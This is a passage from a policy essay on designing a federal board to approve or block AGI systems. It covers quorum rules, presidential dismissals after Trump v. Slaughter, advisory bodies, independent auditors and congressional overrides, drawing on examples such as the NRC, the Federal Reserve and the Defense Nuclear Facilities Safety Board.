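In *Commission Quorums*, Bednar and Phillips (2026) compared the rules of 76 federal commissions and found that 35 had no quorum rule in their statutes. Commissions that write their own rules tend to choose flexible ones. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rules appear to let a single member act, and in 2025 resignations left it with one. The Federal Reserve needs the votes of five of its seven governors for certain decisions, but if fewer than five are in office, a unanimous vote of those who remain is enough. This exception is sensible for a central bank in a crisis, but on an AGI board it would remove the protection of a quorum just when a president had emptied the seats.

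The NRC's fixed quorum of three gives it partial protection, though two votes can still be enough.

Counting all five seats would stop the president's allies from taking over the board, but it might not keep AGI off the market. That depends on what developers may do while the board can't act:

| How the law counts votes | Developers need approval first | Developers may deploy unless the board stops them |
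|---|---|---|
| Four of all five seats | The board can't approve anything, so no new system can be deployed | The board can't stop anything, so every new system can be deployed |
| Four-fifths of sitting members | The remaining three can approve a system if they all agree | The remaining three can stop a system if they all agree |

If votes are counted against all seats, the same two dismissals could therefore block every new system or free every developer from control, depending on whether a system needs the board's approval first. A president who wants AGI deployed has good reason to keep the board full if approval is required, but if the board has to act to stop a system, that president can deregulate by firing two members and leaving their seats empty.

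Presidents sometimes want an agency to stop working. Bednar and Phillips note that Trump removed the leaders of several small agencies that he planned to eliminate. A president usually can't appoint acting members to a commission, so seats stay empty until the Senate confirms new members. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no quorum from 2017 to 2022 and built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases.

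Requiring approval before release is safer for new systems, but it would let a president or an uncooperative Senate block harmless ones. It also doesn't deal with a system that turns out to be dangerous after release. Courts have generally let staff keep using powers that a commission gave them before it lost its quorum. Congress could build on this by letting the board's senior safety official stop a system for 60 days, and for longer while the board lacks a quorum. This is an inference, and its weakness is that the Supreme Court hasn't settled whether a president can directly fire such an official.

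In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Phillips proposes barring an agency from acting unless members of both parties are in office and free to take part. If a president fired everyone from the other party, the agency couldn't act until the Senate confirmed replacements. Phillips argues that this is compatible with *Slaughter* because it protects nobody's job. The argument is plausible but untested, and a court might see the rule as a penalty for using the power to dismiss members. The rule also works only against a president who needs the agency to act.

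Another rule lets members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites, stay after their terms end if leaving would break the quorum. But the rule can't restore a quorum that is already lost. Exchange Monitor noted that the board already lacked a quorum when its acting chair's term ended that October.

### Too much independence or too little

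If Congress gave an AGI board the long terms, secure funding and protection from dismissal that its supporters might want, five unelected people could decide whether the country may use a technology that affects most jobs, medical research and national defence. A utility that couldn't get a reactor licence could burn gas instead, but AGI may have no substitute. If the board made a terrible mistake, voters couldn't remove its members.

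Experts on AGI, like experts on reactors, have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Gorsuch traces the idea of insulated agencies partly to Woodrow Wilson, who as a scholar thought popular sovereignty gave too much power to a "selfish, ignorant, timid, stubborn, or foolish" people. That ugly origin doesn't refute the case for independence, but an AGI board with full protection could easily come to share Wilson's low opinion of the public.

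Another danger is that a president who commands the board could have it approve an ally's system and hold back a rival's on safety grounds. If the test results were secret, hardly anyone could check the board's reasons. Gorsuch warns that presidents can now coordinate several agencies against the same target, so that a company that survives one investigation faces a new rule from another agency. Control of an AGI board would also let presidents block the release of a company's main product.

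The FTC may already show how a commission without an opposition would behave. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) describes an AI policy statement that the FTC issued in the days after the ruling. The FTC asserted that federal consumer law could override some state AI laws, while acknowledging that the statute doesn't expressly say so. Trump had removed both Democrats who might have dissented, though the timing doesn't prove that the White House ordered the statement.

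Presidential control of the board is probably a greater danger for AGI than an overcautious board. The democratic argument for presidential control depends on voters being able to punish a president who misuses the board, but AGI might help that president influence the next election. An overcautious board would be easier to correct, because the president and Congress could agree on a law to overrule it. This argument is weaker if the board's delays let another country deploy a dangerous system first.

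### Designs in between

Publishing reasons may be the easiest improvement. The board could be required to publish each vote, the reasons for it and any White House contact about a pending case within two weeks, and to send dangerous technical details to congressional committees instead of publishing them. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff took a year to write down their full reasons for accepting the delay. Congress already requires a president to give it notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general. It could extend that rule to board members, though it is unclear whether the courts would uphold it after *Slaughter*.

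Congress could also separate advice from decisions. Advisers use no executive power, so Congress may still be able to protect them from dismissal. The democratic objection also hardly applies to them, because they can't block anything. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board works roughly like this. It oversees about 100 facilities but has no power to regulate them, and the Energy Department can reject its recommendations.

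The recent history of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board shows how easily a president and Senate can weaken an independent safety board by leaving seats empty. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reported that only one of its five seats was filled after October 2025. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a board that small could lose its power to issue recommendations or hold hearings. Officials also feared that the Energy Department would take its technical letters less seriously. Feuding among members can also weaken a board, and earlier reviews blamed it for much of this board's decline.

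Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* proposes moving the advice further from the president, to expert agencies inside Congress. An agency could submit a bill only if a bipartisan supermajority of its members agreed, and House and Senate rules would keep the bill from dying in committee. Such an agency could propose AGI risk limits, but it would be far too slow to judge individual systems.

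An article in the legal publication Lawfare suggests giving outside auditors some control while a federal agency keeps the final say. *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* also favours independent verification bodies. Freedman, who wrote it, runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes AI governance ideas. A president can't fire a private auditor, but a developer that pays the auditor can stop hiring it. The board should therefore choose and pay the auditors rather than leave this to the developer, though this is also an inference.

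Congress could overrule the board, but only by passing a law. Over 50 years it adopted nearly 300 provisions that let it cancel executive decisions without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 1983. If the president vetoed a law overturning the board's refusal of a system, 34 senators could sustain the veto and keep the refusal in force. Refusals that lapsed after a year would give elected officials more influence, but the system would then be released if Congress deadlocked. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its refusal should stand until Congress overturns it. Refusals of less dangerous systems could lapse unless the board renewed them with new reasons.

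If approvals expire, Congress also needs to decide what happens to them when the board has too few members to vote. If a hospital's AI system lost its approval because the president had fired two board members, patients would suffer because of a political dispute. Congress could have existing approvals extended automatically until the board could vote again, without allowing any new ones.

The board's powers could expire, like the testing programme in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill. An expiry date would help with Gorsuch's problem, because a president can't use a veto to keep a power that Congress has declined to renew. But it would also help companies that wanted no regulator, since they would only have to persuade Congress to do nothing.
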